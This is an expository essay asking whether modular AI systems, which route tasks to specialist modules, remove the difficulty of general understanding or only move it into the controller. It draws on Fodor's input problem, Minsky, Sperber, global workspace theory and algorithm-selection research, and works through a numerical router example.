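# Modular AI systems and the controller problem: does routing tasks to specialists remove the difficulty or only move it?

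## What modules, controllers and routers are

A modular AI system divides its work among specialised parts and uses another part to decide which of them acts. Suppose a purchasing office asks such a system, in one message, to read a French contract, calculate the penalty for late delivery and draft a reply to the supplier. A language model trained on French legal text can find the penalty clause, a calculator can work out the amount, and a model that writes good business letters can draft the reply. Another part still has to determine that the contract must be read first, that the calculator needs a daily rate and a number of days, and that the letter must include the amount.

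A module is a part of a system that handles a limited class of tasks and that other parts can call without information about how it works. The calculator and the legal model are both modules, though the calculator is a few lines of code and the legal model may have billions of parameters. The controller, also called the meta-controller, is whatever decides which module acts, on what input and when.

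Controllers differ in how much they do. A router makes one choice per input and passes the input on unchanged. Given the purchasing office's message, it would pick one model, perhaps the one with the best record on French documents, and that model would handle the contract, the sum and the letter by itself. An orchestrator also splits the task, writes instructions for the modules and combines their results over several steps.

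*Modular Deep Learning* (Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues, 2023), a survey of modular neural networks, describes the division of labour formally. A routing function r takes the input x, the network's internal representation h of it, or a label t for the kind of task, and returns a vector α of scores, one for each module. An aggregation function g then combines the outputs of the active modules. Routing is "hard" if each score is either on or off, and "soft" if every module gets a continuous weight. Routing can also be learned or fixed. Training sets the parameters of a learned r. A designer specifies a fixed r in advance, and so must already know what each module is good at and which modules each task needs. A fixed r can be as simple as a lookup table, in which case any understanding behind the choice of modules came from the designer.

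The word "module" has a narrower meaning in the philosophy of mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) explains that Jerry Fodor used it chiefly for systems that cannot draw on information stored elsewhere in the mind. Bryson writes in *Modular Representations of Cognitive Phenomena in AI, Psychology and Neuroscience* that usage varies widely even within single disciplines.

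### The controller's jobs

Say the contract sets a penalty of 0.5% of the price per day and the goods came 12 days late. To get from the message to a finished letter, an orchestrator has to:

- recognise the kind of task (a contract, in French, with a sum to work out);
- predict which module will succeed, for instance whether a cheap general model would read the clause as well as the legal model;
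- split the task into reading, calculating and writing;
- phrase the sub-tasks, so that the calculator receives "12 × 0.5%" and not a contract;
- combine the results into one letter that agrees with both the clause and the sum;
- notice failure, for instance that 6% cannot be right because a later clause caps the penalty at 5%.

A router needs at most the first two.

These jobs require very different levels of skill. A small program can tell French from English by counting letter combinations, without understanding contract law. Catching the cap is harder. The calculator did its sum correctly, so seeing that the answer is wrong requires reading the whole contract, which is the legal model's own task. A controller can therefore need the hard skill for one job but not for another, even within a single system handling a single message.

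### Three scales of routing

Routing happens today at three scales. Within a single network, a mixture-of-experts layer uses a small learned scoring function, called the gate, to send each token (a word or part of a word) to a few of many parallel sub-networks. Among separate models, a router picks which one will answer a query. Among tools and agents, an orchestrator chooses what to call at each step of a task and what instructions to give it.

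One message can pass through all of them. An orchestrator may hand the letter to a router, which may pick a model that is itself a mixture of experts. But the specialists at these levels are not alike. In an illustration from *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025), each token is routed by its own scores, so "We" goes to experts 1 and 3 and "love" to experts 2 and 4. Routing a whole input at once tends to group experts by topic. The division is finer when each token is routed separately, so an "expert" at this scale is not much like a specialist in French law.

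*Not Every Input Needs Everything* (2026), a survey of 2,289 studies, nonetheless finds the same two steps at every scale. The controller inspects some evidence about the input, then allocates the work. The evidence and the typical failures differ:

| Scale | Studies | Usual evidence for the choice | Prominent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1,163 | The network's internal state for the token (81%) | Routing collapse (47%), load imbalance (39%) |
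| Query | 672 | An embedding, that is, a list of numbers representing the query (63%) | Miscalibration (75%) |
| Task delegation | 314 | The plan and the current state of the task (68%) | Error propagation (46%) |

Nearly all of the remaining 140 studies work at more than one scale. Routing collapse means that the gate sends almost everything to the same few experts. Load imbalance means that some experts have too much work while others sit idle. A miscalibrated router assigns the wrong probability to a model's success. Error propagation means that an early mistake passes into later steps because the system doesn't detect it in time.

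The evidence also gets weaker as the controller does more. Of the task-delegation comparisons that the survey appraised, 48% have a high risk of bias, compared with 38% overall. Task-delegation studies are also the least likely to separate the effect of routing from the effects of the rest of the system, so a team of agents may score well for reasons that have little to do with the orchestrator. Across the whole literature, only a quarter of the empirical papers report how much their results vary between repeated runs.

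A controller can do one part of a job well and another badly. In *When Are Experts Misrouted?*, Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared the routes that trained gates chose with other routes through the same frozen network that use the same amount of compute. The gates chose well on tokens that the model predicts with confidence. On the uncertain tokens that matter most in hard reasoning, the gates' rankings of routes did not indicate which was better, although better routes than the chosen ones existed. This held in all four models they tested.

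### Why people build modular systems

The most obvious reason to build a modular system is to save computation, money and storage. *The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how a mixture of experts can hold far more parameters while the computation for each token stays bounded. A router can also keep easy questions away from an expensive model. Pfeiffer and colleagues point out that a developer who adapts a large model to several tasks can store a small add-on module for each one instead of a full copy of the model.

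Modules also let developers train and repair one part of a system without changing the rest. When a single network learns many tasks, the training signals can interfere with one another, and new training can erase what the network learned earlier. Interference occurs in multilingual models because each language changes the shared parameters in a different way. Using a separate module for each language limits the problem, and developers can combine modules to handle tasks for which no training data exist. Pfeiffer and colleagues give the example of Guaraní, a South American language with no annotated data for dependency parsing (working out which word in a sentence depends on which). Developers can train one module on Guaraní and another on parsing in other languages, then use them together to parse Guaraní, a task on which neither was trained.

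The purchasing office would want modules for their specialised skill. A calculator does not make multiplication errors, and a model trained on contracts may find a clause that a general model misses.

Bryson, reviewing modular systems for robots and virtual characters, reports that simple modules acting independently tend to interfere with each other. Most such systems therefore added some form of arbitration, ranging from a top-level reasoning system that controls the modules to schemes in which every module votes.

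The relocation objection is that a controller can send work to the right module only if it understands the work well enough to know what it requires. That understanding is the hard capability the modules were meant to supply, so modularity moves the difficulty into the controller without reducing it.

### Pandemonium, the Society of Mind and the meta-controller

Modular designs are much older than language models, and so is the worry about the controller at the top. In *Pandemonium*, Selfridge (1959) proposed a machine for recognising patterns that nobody can fully specify in advance. His example was a typewriter that takes dictation, though he did not claim his model could learn this. He argued for many processes working in parallel, partly because a machine made of nearly independent modules is easier to modify than one whose parts all interact.

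The machine has four levels of what Selfridge called demons. Data demons at the bottom store the input and pass it on. Computational demons perform calculations on it. Above them, each cognitive demon weighs the results and computes a "shriek", and the decision demon at the top selects the loudest. This controller needs almost no ability, since it only finds the largest of several numbers. Each specialist computes its own fitness for the input, and the machine works only if the shrieks are comparable, because a demon that shrieks loudly at everything is always selected. Selfridge's design still has to predict which module will succeed, but it spreads that job over the modules.

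Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) applied the idea to the whole of thought. Singh's *Examining the Society of Mind* (2003) traces the theory to discussions between Minsky and Seymour Papert at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the early 1970s, after their group had built a robot that copied structures of children's blocks. No single method had worked well, even for seeing a block. Minsky proposes in his prologue that a mind consists of many small, mindless processes called agents. An agent called Builder makes towers by switching on the agents Begin, Add and End, and Add in turn switches on Find, Put and Get.

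In *The World of Blocks*, Minsky asks the theorist to check at every step that "none of our agents is, itself, intelligent." Otherwise the theory would hide the intelligence in one of its parts, like the nineteenth-century chess machine that Edgar Allan Poe exposed, which had a human player inside. When an agent has to do something complicated, Minsky replaces it with a group of agents that do simpler things. By this rule, a theory that relies on a clever controller is unfinished until the controller is broken up in the same way.

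It is less clear that the analysis can always be finished, and Builder is weak evidence that it can. Minsky concedes in *Hierarchies*, a later section of the book, that Builder does not decide which agents get which jobs, because someone has already arranged that. It follows fixed steps without planning and cannot deal with accidents. Pfeiffer and colleagues would call this fixed routing. For what Builder cannot do, Minsky imagined further machinery, including a "B brain" that watches the main one for trouble such as feedback cycles. Nobody has built the full model. According to Bryson, the working programs the book describes were mostly traditional single-problem systems under central control.

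The term "meta-controller" is used in hierarchical reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from reward at more than one level. Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent in which a meta-controller observes the environment's state and picks a goal. A lower part, which they call the "controller" although it does the work of a module, then picks actions until it reaches the goal or the episode ends. A critic checks whether the agent has reached the goal and, if so, gives the lower part an internal reward, while the meta-controller learns from the environment's own reward. *Feature Control as Intrinsic Motivation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2017) also uses the term for a policy that sets subgoals, on a slower time scale than the policy that acts. Both designs build on the "managers" of Peter Dayan and Geoffrey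 Hinton, which passed decisions down from coarse to fine, and on the "options" of Richard Sutton and his co-workers, which are multi-step policies that an agent can select as if each were a single action.

In one test by Kulkarni and colleagues, six states stand in a row and the agent starts in the second. Moving left always works, but moving right works only half the time and otherwise takes the agent left. The episode ends at the first state, with a reward of 1 if the agent has visited the sixth state and 0.01 if it has not. Ordinary Q-learning, a standard one-level method, learned to go straight to the first state for 0.01. The two-level agent averaged about 0.13 over ten runs. The best possible strategy would average about 0.21, because even an agent that always tries to move right reaches the sixth state only one time in five. The meta-controller had learned to set the fourth, fifth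 and sixth states as goals, and the internal reward led the agent to states it would otherwise rarely have visited.

Dividing the work made this problem easier, and the meta-controller did not need to be good at walking. But the researchers had already done part of the splitting by writing the list of six goals it chose from, and all of the checking by supplying the critic it relied on.

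## The argument that the controller needs the hard capability

Written out in steps, the relocation objection runs as follows:

1. Each module handles only a narrow class of tasks.
2. So each task has to reach a module that can handle it.
3. Finding that module requires understanding the task.
4. Understanding an arbitrary task is the general ability that the modules should have supplied.
5. So the controller already has that general ability.

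A lot depends on how much understanding the third step requires. The purchasing office's controller has to see that the message involves a contract, a sum and a letter. It may or may not have to see that a later clause caps the penalty. Depending on the answer, the argument supports one of three conclusions:

- The controller needs all of the capability. It could have done every module's work itself, so the modules save time or money at best.
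- The controller needs some general capability. It must grasp requests on any subject well enough to see what they call for, though it could not carry most of them out.
- The controller needs some non-trivial skill, such as telling a French contract from an English letter.

Modularity fails to reduce the difficulty only if the controller must have all of the capability. To show that it must, the argument has to assume that understanding a task means being able to do it, which isn't true in ordinary life. Someone who finds water coming through the ceiling knows to call a plumber but may have no idea how to mend a pipe. If the controller needs only some general capability, modularity has moved part of the difficulty and removed the rest. Few people would deny that a controller needs some skill, but modularity is still a good design if it replaces a hard problem with an easier one.

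The first step is also weaker than it sounds for AI systems. A calculator is narrow, but a language model trained on contracts can still write a passable letter, so a controller that assigns it that task loses only some quality. The system depends less on the controller's choices when its modules' abilities overlap more.

### The worry in artificial intelligence

In 1984 the philosopher Daniel Dennett illustrated the worry with a story about robots, which *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem* (Shanahan and Baars, 2005) retells. A robot has to fetch an object from a wagon in a room where a time bomb is about to go off. The first robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The designers build a second robot that works out all the consequences of an action before it acts. The bomb explodes while this robot is still deducing facts about the colour of the walls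 and the turning of the wheels. The third robot can tell relevant consequences from irrelevant ones, but it sits still until the explosion because it is busy listing thousands of irrelevant consequences to ignore.

The third robot has the defect one would expect from the relocation objection. Its designers added a part to select which information the rest of the robot should process, but to make that selection, the part had to process all the information itself.

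Philosophers call the question of how a system can apply the relevant part of its information to a task without examining all of it the frame problem. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes introduced the term in 1969 for a narrower puzzle in logic, which was how to describe what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged. Shanahan and Baars report that researchers more or less solved the narrower puzzle in the 1990s. Dennett had warned that such solutions might succeed by "driving a (deeper) difficulty into some other quarter of the broad problem" (quoted in Stephens, *How to Stop Thinking*, 2008).

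Jerry Fodor wrote in 1987 that engineers could build machines that parse sentences or play chess, but would meet the frame problem as soon as they tried to build one that could "make breakfast without burning down the house". He thought this was because smart processes aren't modular. Language models have since become good at much everyday reasoning, but they are very broad systems, so their success is no evidence that a narrow part could do the selecting. It does make the objection less damaging in practice, because a designer who accepts that the controller needs general ability can now use one with a good deal of it.

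Shanahan and Baars think Dennett's robot misleads people because it has an absurd design, in which it goes through a long list one item at a time. A large store of information doesn't have to be slow to search. If a computer keeps n items in a balanced, ordered tree, the number of steps needed to find one grows only with the logarithm of n, so finding one item among a billion takes about 30 steps. This is a good answer to the claim that there is too much to search, but an ordered tree helps only if the items are sorted by what the searcher is looking for. A computer can quickly find every document that contains the word "penalty", but finding everything that bears on whether the purchasing office should accept late goods is harder, because nobody has indexed the facts by their relevance to that question.

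### Fodor's input problem

Fodor developed the argument furthest in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). He argued against massive modularity, the thesis that the whole mind, including the parts that reason and plan, consists of modules. He called his argument the input problem, and Clarke sets it out step by step in *The Mind Almost Works That Way*.

Suppose a mind has just two modules, M1 for thinking about triangles and M2 for thinking about squares. Each can respond only to a representation's form, not its meaning, much as a vending machine responds to a coin's size and weight. So each representation of a triangle must have some formal property, P1, that switches M1 on, and each representation of a square must have another, P2, that switches M2 on. Something must have assigned these properties before M1 and M2 started work.

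A single mechanism might take in all the representations and assign P1 to some and P2 to others. That mechanism deals with both triangles and squares, so it is less specialised than either module, and the mind is not modular throughout. Alternatively, there might be two mechanisms, BOX2 for assigning P1 and BOX3 for assigning P2. Then something has to send the right representations to each box. It could attach a label such as GOTO-BOX-2 or GOTO-BOX-3, but either a single mechanism attaches both labels or two mechanisms attach one each, so the same problem recurs. Either there is a less specialised sorter somewhere or the series of sorters never ends. Fodor concluded, in a passage that Stephens quotes, that "each modular computational mechanism presupposes computational mechanisms less modular than itself".

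The series could end at the senses. Triangles and squares affect the eye differently, so the visual signal might already contain the necessary difference. Fodor thought this might work for perception but not for thought, and his test case was the best-known module in evolutionary psychology.

Leda Cosmides and John Tooby proposed that people have a special module for detecting cheats. Their evidence came from a card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show E, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Checking the rule requires turning over the E and the 7, but many people don't turn over the 7. They do much better on some puzzles with the same logical form but more familiar content. Cosmides and Tooby argued that people reason well when the rule is a social contract that someone might break, because this activates the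 cheat-detecting module.

Fodor replied that before that module can look for cheating, something has to establish that the situation is a social exchange. No colour, shape or sound is common to all social exchanges. The clues are very subtle, and working out what they add up to "takes thinking". Even for language, nobody has a complete account of how the mind recognises the relevant input, because although the ear can pick up fairly reliable cues that a sound is speech, people also take in language by reading and by watching sign language.

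As a matter of logic, a mechanism that sorts inputs between two modules has to accept a wider range of inputs than either module does. The input problem also includes the empirical claim that this sorting takes a kind of thinking that no module can do.

Whether the logical point matters depends on what counts as a module. Barrett and Kurzban (2006), in *Modularity in cognition*, define modules by functional specialisation, so any part with a particular job is a module. By that definition, a mechanism that sorts every input is itself a module, because sorting is its job. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, Egeland (2024), in a defence of the debate, argues that most supporters of massive modularity also require each module to have a restricted subject matter, and a sorter for all subjects would break that rule. The dispute matters to philosophers who want to know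 whether the mind is entirely modular, but it hardly matters to an engineer, who can put an unspecialised part in the middle of a system. The engineer needs to know how capable that part has to be, and only Fodor's claim about the world bears on that.

Fodor made the claim because he thought anything a person knows can turn out to be relevant to what they should believe. In principle, he wrote, "our botany constrains our astronomy". People also prefer explanations that are simple and disturb their other beliefs as little as possible, and they can judge this only by looking at a whole set of beliefs. Philosophers call this kind of reasoning abduction, or inference to the best explanation. If recognising a social exchange takes abduction, a mechanism with access to only a little information will often fail to recognise one.

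Clarke doesn't believe that routing takes this much thought. A customer facing a dishonest car salesman does not first reason that used-car lots are places where people cheat. A mind that had to reason this way about every detail of daily life would soon be overloaded. Fodor told Clarke in an email that the thinking need not be explicit, so their positions are closer than they look. Sorting can be fast and unconscious and still require skill and a lot of knowledge. Clarke also accepts that the mind cannot be completely modular, because information from different modules has to come together somewhere.

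### A switchboard and a triage nurse

A part that accepts every input need not be highly capable. An automatic telephone exchange accepts every call in a town, whatever the call is about. By Fodor's measure, it is less specialised than any surgeon or baker it connects, yet it is also far less capable.

The exchange needs little capability because the caller dials a number. The number serves the same purpose as P1 and P2 in Fodor's example, and the exchange doesn't have to assign it. The caller has already worked out that she needs a surgeon, and the telephone company has compiled a directory. So the exchange is a clear case of a controller without the hard capability, but most of the difficulty has moved to the caller. Much the same happens when an AI company lets its users choose from a menu of models.

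A triage nurse in an emergency department sees every arriving patient, decides how urgent each case is and often chooses which team should deal with it. If a man has a drooping face and slurred speech, the nurse can call the stroke team within a minute, without being able to read a brain scan or remove a clot, because the signs are quick to check and closely linked to stroke. The nurse is the controller in this example and lacks most of the specialists' capability.

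But other patients are harder to send to the right specialist. An older woman with diabetes may have a heart attack and complain only of nausea and tiredness. A nurse who looks only for chest pain will leave her in the waiting room. To catch such cases, the nurse needs some knowledge of every branch of medicine, though much less of each than a specialist has. The middle conclusion is that the controller likewise needs some general capability, while the modules still supply most of the skill.

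A defender of the stronger conclusion can reply that a nurse brings a whole human mind to the job, and that nobody knows how much of that mind the job uses. Written triage scales suggest that rules can cover a good part of the job. The Emergency Severity Index, which many American hospitals use, has the nurse ask whether the patient needs immediate life-saving treatment, whether it would be risky to wait, and how many kinds of resources, such as blood tests and scans, the patient will probably need. The first question usually has an obvious answer, but the second leaves a lot to the nurse's judgement, including whether the woman with nausea can safely wait.

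The nurse also has advantages that many controllers lack. She can ask questions and take a pulse before she decides, and she can check on patients while they wait. A specialist who receives the wrong patient can send them on. A router that sees one message and makes one choice can do none of this. How capable a controller has to be therefore depends on whether easily observed signs reliably indicate the right module, and on whether anyone can correct a mistake. For some well-defined problems, mathematicians can prove how much easier it is to choose a method than to use it. Skill in sorting does not help when no department treats the patient's illness.

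### Modules that select themselves

In several replies to Fodor, critics argue that no sorter is needed. They reject the third step of the argument, that something has to understand a task before the right module can receive it.

Barrett (2005), in *Enzymatic computation and cognitive modularity*, models cognitive modules on enzymes. An enzyme sits among many kinds of molecule and acts only on those that fit it, and nothing directs the molecules to it. In Barrett's model, modules likewise share a pool of unsorted information. Each module has a template, takes up whatever matches, processes it and returns the result to the pool, where other modules may use it. Modules can also attach tags to information, which change how other modules treat it. In Fodor's example, M1 would have a template for triangles, so no box would have to assign P1 and the regress would never begin.

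Hung (2014), in *Why the Enzyme Model of Modularity Fails to Explain Higher Cognitive Processes*, replies that the enzyme model avoids the regress "only at a high cost". He accepts that the model lets modules communicate. But he argues that higher thought must also be sensitive to what representations mean, and that the model responds only to their form.

Suppose the legal module has a template for the word "penalty". The template will match a football report that mentions a penalty, but it will miss a clause in the purchasing office's contract under which "the price shall be reduced" for each day of delay. Another module could tag that clause as a penalty, but that module would then have to interpret the clause.

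How serious this is depends on how well form predicts meaning in the material. For triangles, it does so very well. Modern routers often compare embeddings, and training tends to give similar embeddings to texts with similar meanings. In a trained system, matching by form and matching by meaning differ in degree, so an embedding-based template would probably pick up the reduced price. It could still miss the cap on the penalty, which matters only because of another clause.

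Dan Sperber replies that modules compete for the brain's resources. In *In Defense of Massive Modularity*, Sperber (2001) gives the example of someone who wakes up, sees a wet street and infers that it has rained. On the first of the month the city washes the street, and a person who remembers this will not draw the inference. Sperber argues that no higher process has to prompt the memory. The fact about street-washing becomes more salient when "the street is wet" and "it is the first of the month" are both active, so the module that uses this fact gets more resources. Each module still follows a simple local rule, but the mind as a whole responds to context. Sperber admitted that the idea was vague and that the lack of a refutation was only weak support for it.

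In a later paper, *Modularity and relevance*, Sperber (2005) explains more of the mechanism. He starts from an idealised frog that has one module for catching flies and another for escaping predators. If a fly and a predator appear together, escape always takes priority, so the frog needs no controller beyond a fixed order of priority. People have far too many modules for a fixed order to work well, and at any moment many of them have something to process but not enough energy to process it.

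The brain could calculate the expected effort and benefit of running each module, but the calculation would itself use energy. Sperber thinks the brain relies on a method that uses less, similar to how the body supplies its muscles. Local chemistry adjusts blood flow to the work a muscle is doing, without anything calculating how much oxygen the muscle needs. Similarly, coarse physical signs in the brain may indicate how much effort a process is taking and how much effect it is having. If two processes take equal effort, energy flows to the one having more effect. If their effects are also equal but one is declining, energy flows to the other. Some modules, such as those for danger, start with higher priority. Sperber doesn't rule out devices that help allocate energy, but he thinks it implausible that a central one does most of the allocating, for the same reasons that markets do better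 than central planning.

Shanahan and Baars rely on competition too, and add a way of sharing the results. In their model, many specialist processes run at once and compete for access to a "global workspace". The workspace broadcasts whatever gets in to all the other specialists, which can then respond. Their example is a person who sees an elephant in an inkblot. A central searcher would have to check whether the blot looks like a face, then a butterfly, and so on until it reached elephants. In the model, one specialist instead checks constantly for elephant shapes and becomes active when it finds one. Engineers have used the basic design for decades in "blackboard" systems, where separate programs read from and write to a shared store.

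The brain evidence they cite is stronger for sharing information than for selecting it. In one imaging study, words that people saw unconsciously activated only the visual areas for words, while the same words seen consciously also activated regions at the front and sides of the brain. This fits a mind that broadcasts some of its contents widely, but it doesn't show how the brain chooses what to broadcast, which is the controller's job.

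### Where the difficulty goes when modules compete

Shanahan and Baars describe in a footnote how the competition could be programmed. Each process rates its own relevance, and a central mechanism picks the process with the highest rating. As in Selfridge's Pandemonium, the central mechanism is trivial, and each module has to judge its own relevance.

Some modules can judge their relevance to a task without extra work. A process that looks for elephant shapes already has to measure how well the blot fits an elephant, and that measurement also serves as its bid.

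Other modules produce answers that are hard to check, so their bids are predictions. A module trained only on contracts may have little basis for predicting how well it would do on a patent, and even less for predicting whether another module would do better. The bids also have to be comparable, as Selfridge's shrieks had to be. Sperber's comparison with markets is apt, but it counts against him, because every buyer and seller in a market can read the prices, and a designer who wants modules to compete has to build something equivalent.

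Systems that find analogies show how a quick first judgement can help. Given a new situation, such a system has to find stored cases with a similar structure, and the useful case may come from a completely different subject. One system that Shanahan and Baars discuss, ARCS, has a worst-case running time on a serial computer that grows with n²m⁴, where n is the number of stored cases and m is the number of statements in the largest one. Doubling n therefore makes the search take four times as long, and doubling m makes it take sixteen times as long. Shanahan and Baars concede that this gives their argument only modest support. Another system, MAC/FAC ("many are called, few are chosen"), works in two stages. A fast, crude filter goes through all the stored cases and passes a manageable number to a slower, more careful matcher.

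The hard skill is in the careful matcher, and the filter lets the system use it sparingly, so most of the selecting is much easier than the task. However, a case that looks nothing like the new situation on the surface may fail the filter's crude test and never reach the careful matcher.

People make mistakes that look like this. Sperber imagines giving a lecture in London with his Paris dentist in the second row. He looks at the dentist's face as often as at the faces of colleagues he recognises at once, but he recognises the dentist only near the end because he never expected to see him there. The module that could have recognised the face had the input it needed but did not get the resources. He also describes a well-known experiment in which about half the people watching a basketball exercise on a screen failed to see a person in a gorilla suit walk through the middle of it.

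Competition also requires specialists to run before the system can choose among them, which is a bigger problem for AI than for brains. Sperber's signs of effort and effect exist only once a module has started working, and Shanahan and Baars have all their specialists running all the time. They can point to the brain's 100 billion neurons, which work in parallel. An AI company that ran all its large models on every query to see which was doing best would lose the savings that made routing attractive.

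Competition therefore moves the difficulty into the modules, but it also removes some of it. "Does this look like an elephant?" is a narrower question than "What does this look like?", and a module can answer it with narrower knowledge. The gain is smallest where Fodor predicted, in cheat detection. A cheat-detecting module that had to bid for its own inputs would itself have to recognise social exchanges from subtle clues, and dividing the work among modules doesn't make that judgement easier.

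### Combining what the modules produce

A second objection to massive modularity, the domain integration problem, is that even if every input reaches the right module, the results still have to be combined. People routinely have thoughts that cross subjects. For example, someone can think about horses, then about a landslide, then wonder how the one led to the other. This requires a mechanism that can combine the outputs of a module for animals with those of a module for physical objects, and such a mechanism would not be specialised in either.

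Carruthers, in *On Fodor's Problem*, suggests that language combines the outputs of different modules. One module produces "The toy is in the corner with the long wall on the left" and another produces "The toy is by the blue wall". Grammar allows extra adjectives, so the language system can put "blue" in front of "wall" in the first sentence and get "The toy is in the corner with the long blue wall on the left". It can do this without knowing much about space or colour, but it needs to establish that both sentences are about the same wall. Carruthers proposes that it does so through links to current perception or recent memory.

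The person can then say the combined sentence silently to themselves. The part of the mind that understands speech processes it as if it had come from outside, and all the modules receive it at once, so nothing has to divide it up by subject first. Carruthers's answer to the input problem therefore resembles the global workspace. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that other philosophers doubt whether language can do all this.

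The example of the toy is easy because its two sentences fit together. The purchasing office's 6% penalty and 5% cap conflict, but a system equipped only with grammar could join them into one grammatical sentence without detecting the conflict. On Carruthers's account, every module would receive the joined sentence, and a module that covers both contracts and percentages might detect the conflict. If no module covers both, the controller has to find the conflict itself, which requires some of the legal module's skill.

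The middle conclusion is therefore most plausible for combining results, a job that orchestrators have and routers don't. A controller can often decide where to send a task from signs that are easy to detect. There is less reason to expect such signs when two expert answers conflict, since each answer can look correct by itself.

### Who controls the controller?

If choosing a module takes intelligence, then the controller presumably has parts of its own, and something has to choose among those. Philosophers call this the homunculus regress, after the Latin for "little man". A theory in which a little man in the head watches a screen doesn't explain how people see, because the little man has to see too.

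Dennett answered the regress in *Brainstorms* (1978) by arguing that an inner agent is a bad explanation only if it has all the abilities it is supposed to explain. A theorist can replace an intelligent agent with a team of less intelligent ones, each with a smaller job, then replace each of those with an even simpler team. This continues until the agents are so simple that a machine can do what they do, such as answering yes or no. Minsky followed the same rule with Builder.

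Parts become less intelligent as one goes down through Dennett's levels, and less specialised as one goes back through Fodor's sorters. The two series are compatible, though they seem to run in opposite directions, because a part can be both unintelligent and unspecialised, as the telephone exchange is. One sorter could check whether an input is text or an image, a second whether the text is in French, and a third whether it contains numbers. Each would accept a very wide range of inputs and make one simple check. Ten yes-or-no checks can distinguish 1,024 modules, so a chain of simple sorters can serve a large system.

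The chain works only if simple questions lead to the right module. Dennett's reply stops the regress by showing that a controller can consist of parts simpler than itself. It doesn't show that any particular controller divides up this way, or that the whole controller is simpler than the modules it serves, since a very capable controller could also be made of simple parts. Fodor would add that some judgements don't divide. If the best explanation is the one that fits a whole body of belief most simply, then no small part of the mind can test for it, and a chain of small questions may never reach the answer. Sperber thinks a network of limited modules can behave as if it had made such a judgement, even though no module made it.

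People who do well at one kind of demanding mental task tend to do well at others. This could mean that all these tasks draw on one general mechanism, but the Stanford Encyclopedia points out that specialised modules that share some parts would produce the same pattern. Studies of human differences therefore don't decide between the two explanations.

Collins (2005), in *On the input problem for massive modularity*, separates the logical and empirical halves of Fodor's argument. He denies that massive modularity is logically self-defeating. He accepts that getting inputs to the right processes is a real empirical problem, but calls it "a problem for everyone". Collins is not a partisan of massive modularity, and in another discussion he agrees with the general thrust of Fodor's case against it.

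His point applies to AI systems. According to the relocation objection, a modular system is no better off than a system without modules. But a single large model that receives the purchasing office's message also has to work out that the contract comes first, which facts bear on the sum, and that a later clause caps the penalty. It does this somewhere in its billions of parameters, where nobody can point to a controller. If the need to understand an arbitrary task counts against a modular design, it counts against the single model too.

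## When choosing a solver is easier than solving the problem

Computer scientists have studied the controller's choice since the 1970s, mostly for mathematical problems on which they can measure exactly how well each method does. The standard statement of the question comes from Rice (1975), in *The Algorithm Selection Problem*. His framework has five parts:

- the problem space, which contains every problem x that might arrive;
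- the features f(x), a list of measurements of x;
- the algorithm space, which contains the available methods;
- the performance measure p(A, x), which records how well method A does on problem x, for instance how fast or how accurate it is;
- the selection map S, which takes the features and returns a method, S(f(x)).

The task is to find the map S whose choices perform best. For the purchasing office, x is a message, and f(x) might record its length, its language and whether it contains numbers. S receives only these features, so anything f leaves out cannot affect the choice.

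*ASlib* (2015), which describes a library of test cases for selection methods, defines "best" as the best expected performance over the distribution of problems the system receives. A selector can therefore score well while failing on rare problems. The time spent computing a problem's features also counts. If this takes ten seconds and the better choice of method saves eight, the selector makes the system slower.

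Researchers compare a selector with the best single model, which has the highest average score in the pool, and with the oracle router, an unattainable ideal that uses hindsight to pick, for each query, a model that answered it correctly. According to the survey *Automated Algorithm Selection* (2018), a selector can be expected to beat the best single method by a wide margin if the methods have high complementarity, meaning they fail on different inputs, and if there are informative features that take little computation.

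*Automated Algorithm Selection* (2022), a paper on selectors that don't use features, points out that Rice's framework gives no method for finding features that are both informative and easy to compute. In Rice's terms, the relocation objection is that no easily computed feature is informative enough, so computing f(x) takes as much skill as solving x. Whether this is true depends on the pool of modules.

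### Two extreme pools

Suppose a pool has two modules, one that answers "yes" to every question and one that answers "no". For any yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, so a controller that always picks the right module is also answering every question. Choosing and solving are equally hard here, because anyone who can do one can do the other with no extra work.

Suppose one module always answers yes, another always answers no, and a controller must choose between them when the question is whether a given computer program will ever stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can answer this question correctly in every case, so no controller can always choose the correct module. The survey *Algorithm Selection for Search* credits Guo (2003) with showing, more generally, that no procedure can solve the algorithm selection problem in all cases.

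Nobody would build the yes/no system, but it shows that the relocation objection is correct for some pools and that an oracle router's score can mislead. If the correct answer to half of the questions is "yes", each module scores 50% and the oracle router scores 100%. A developer might think a better router could close the 50-point gap, but a router could do so only by answering the questions itself.

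At the other extreme is a pool with one module for translating French, one for arithmetic and one for chess. The controller can tell a French sentence, a sum and a chess position apart in one pass over the characters, and it needs almost none of the chess module's ability to do so. Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that perfect play on an n × n board takes time exponential in n, whereas the time needed to recognise a chess position grows only in proportion to the number of characters used to write it.

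### A pool between the extremes

Real pools usually contain modules whose abilities overlap. Suppose half of a system's queries are about maths and half are about law. Model A correctly answers 90% of the maths questions and 60% of the law questions, while Model B correctly answers 60% of the maths questions and 90% of the law questions.

| Strategy | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Best single model (A or B for everything) | 75% |
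| Router that identifies the type correctly 95% of the time | 88.5% |
| Router that always identifies the type correctly | 90% |
| Oracle router, if the models' errors are independent | 96% |

The router in the second row sends 95% of queries to the stronger model for their subject, which gets 90% of them right. The other 5% go to the weaker model, which gets 60% right. Overall accuracy is therefore 0.95 × 90% + 0.05 × 60% = 88.5%. A router that identifies the subject with accuracy a scores 60% + a × 30%, so it beats the best single model whenever a is above 50%.

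The oracle router fails only when both models are wrong. On maths questions, A is wrong 10% of the time and B 40% of the time, so if their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of questions. The figure is also 4% for law.

The oracle router beats the best single model by 21 points, and knowing the type of each question is enough to gain 15 of them. Telling a maths question from a law question is much easier than answering either, so the objection that routing only moves the difficulty is wrong for most of the available gain.

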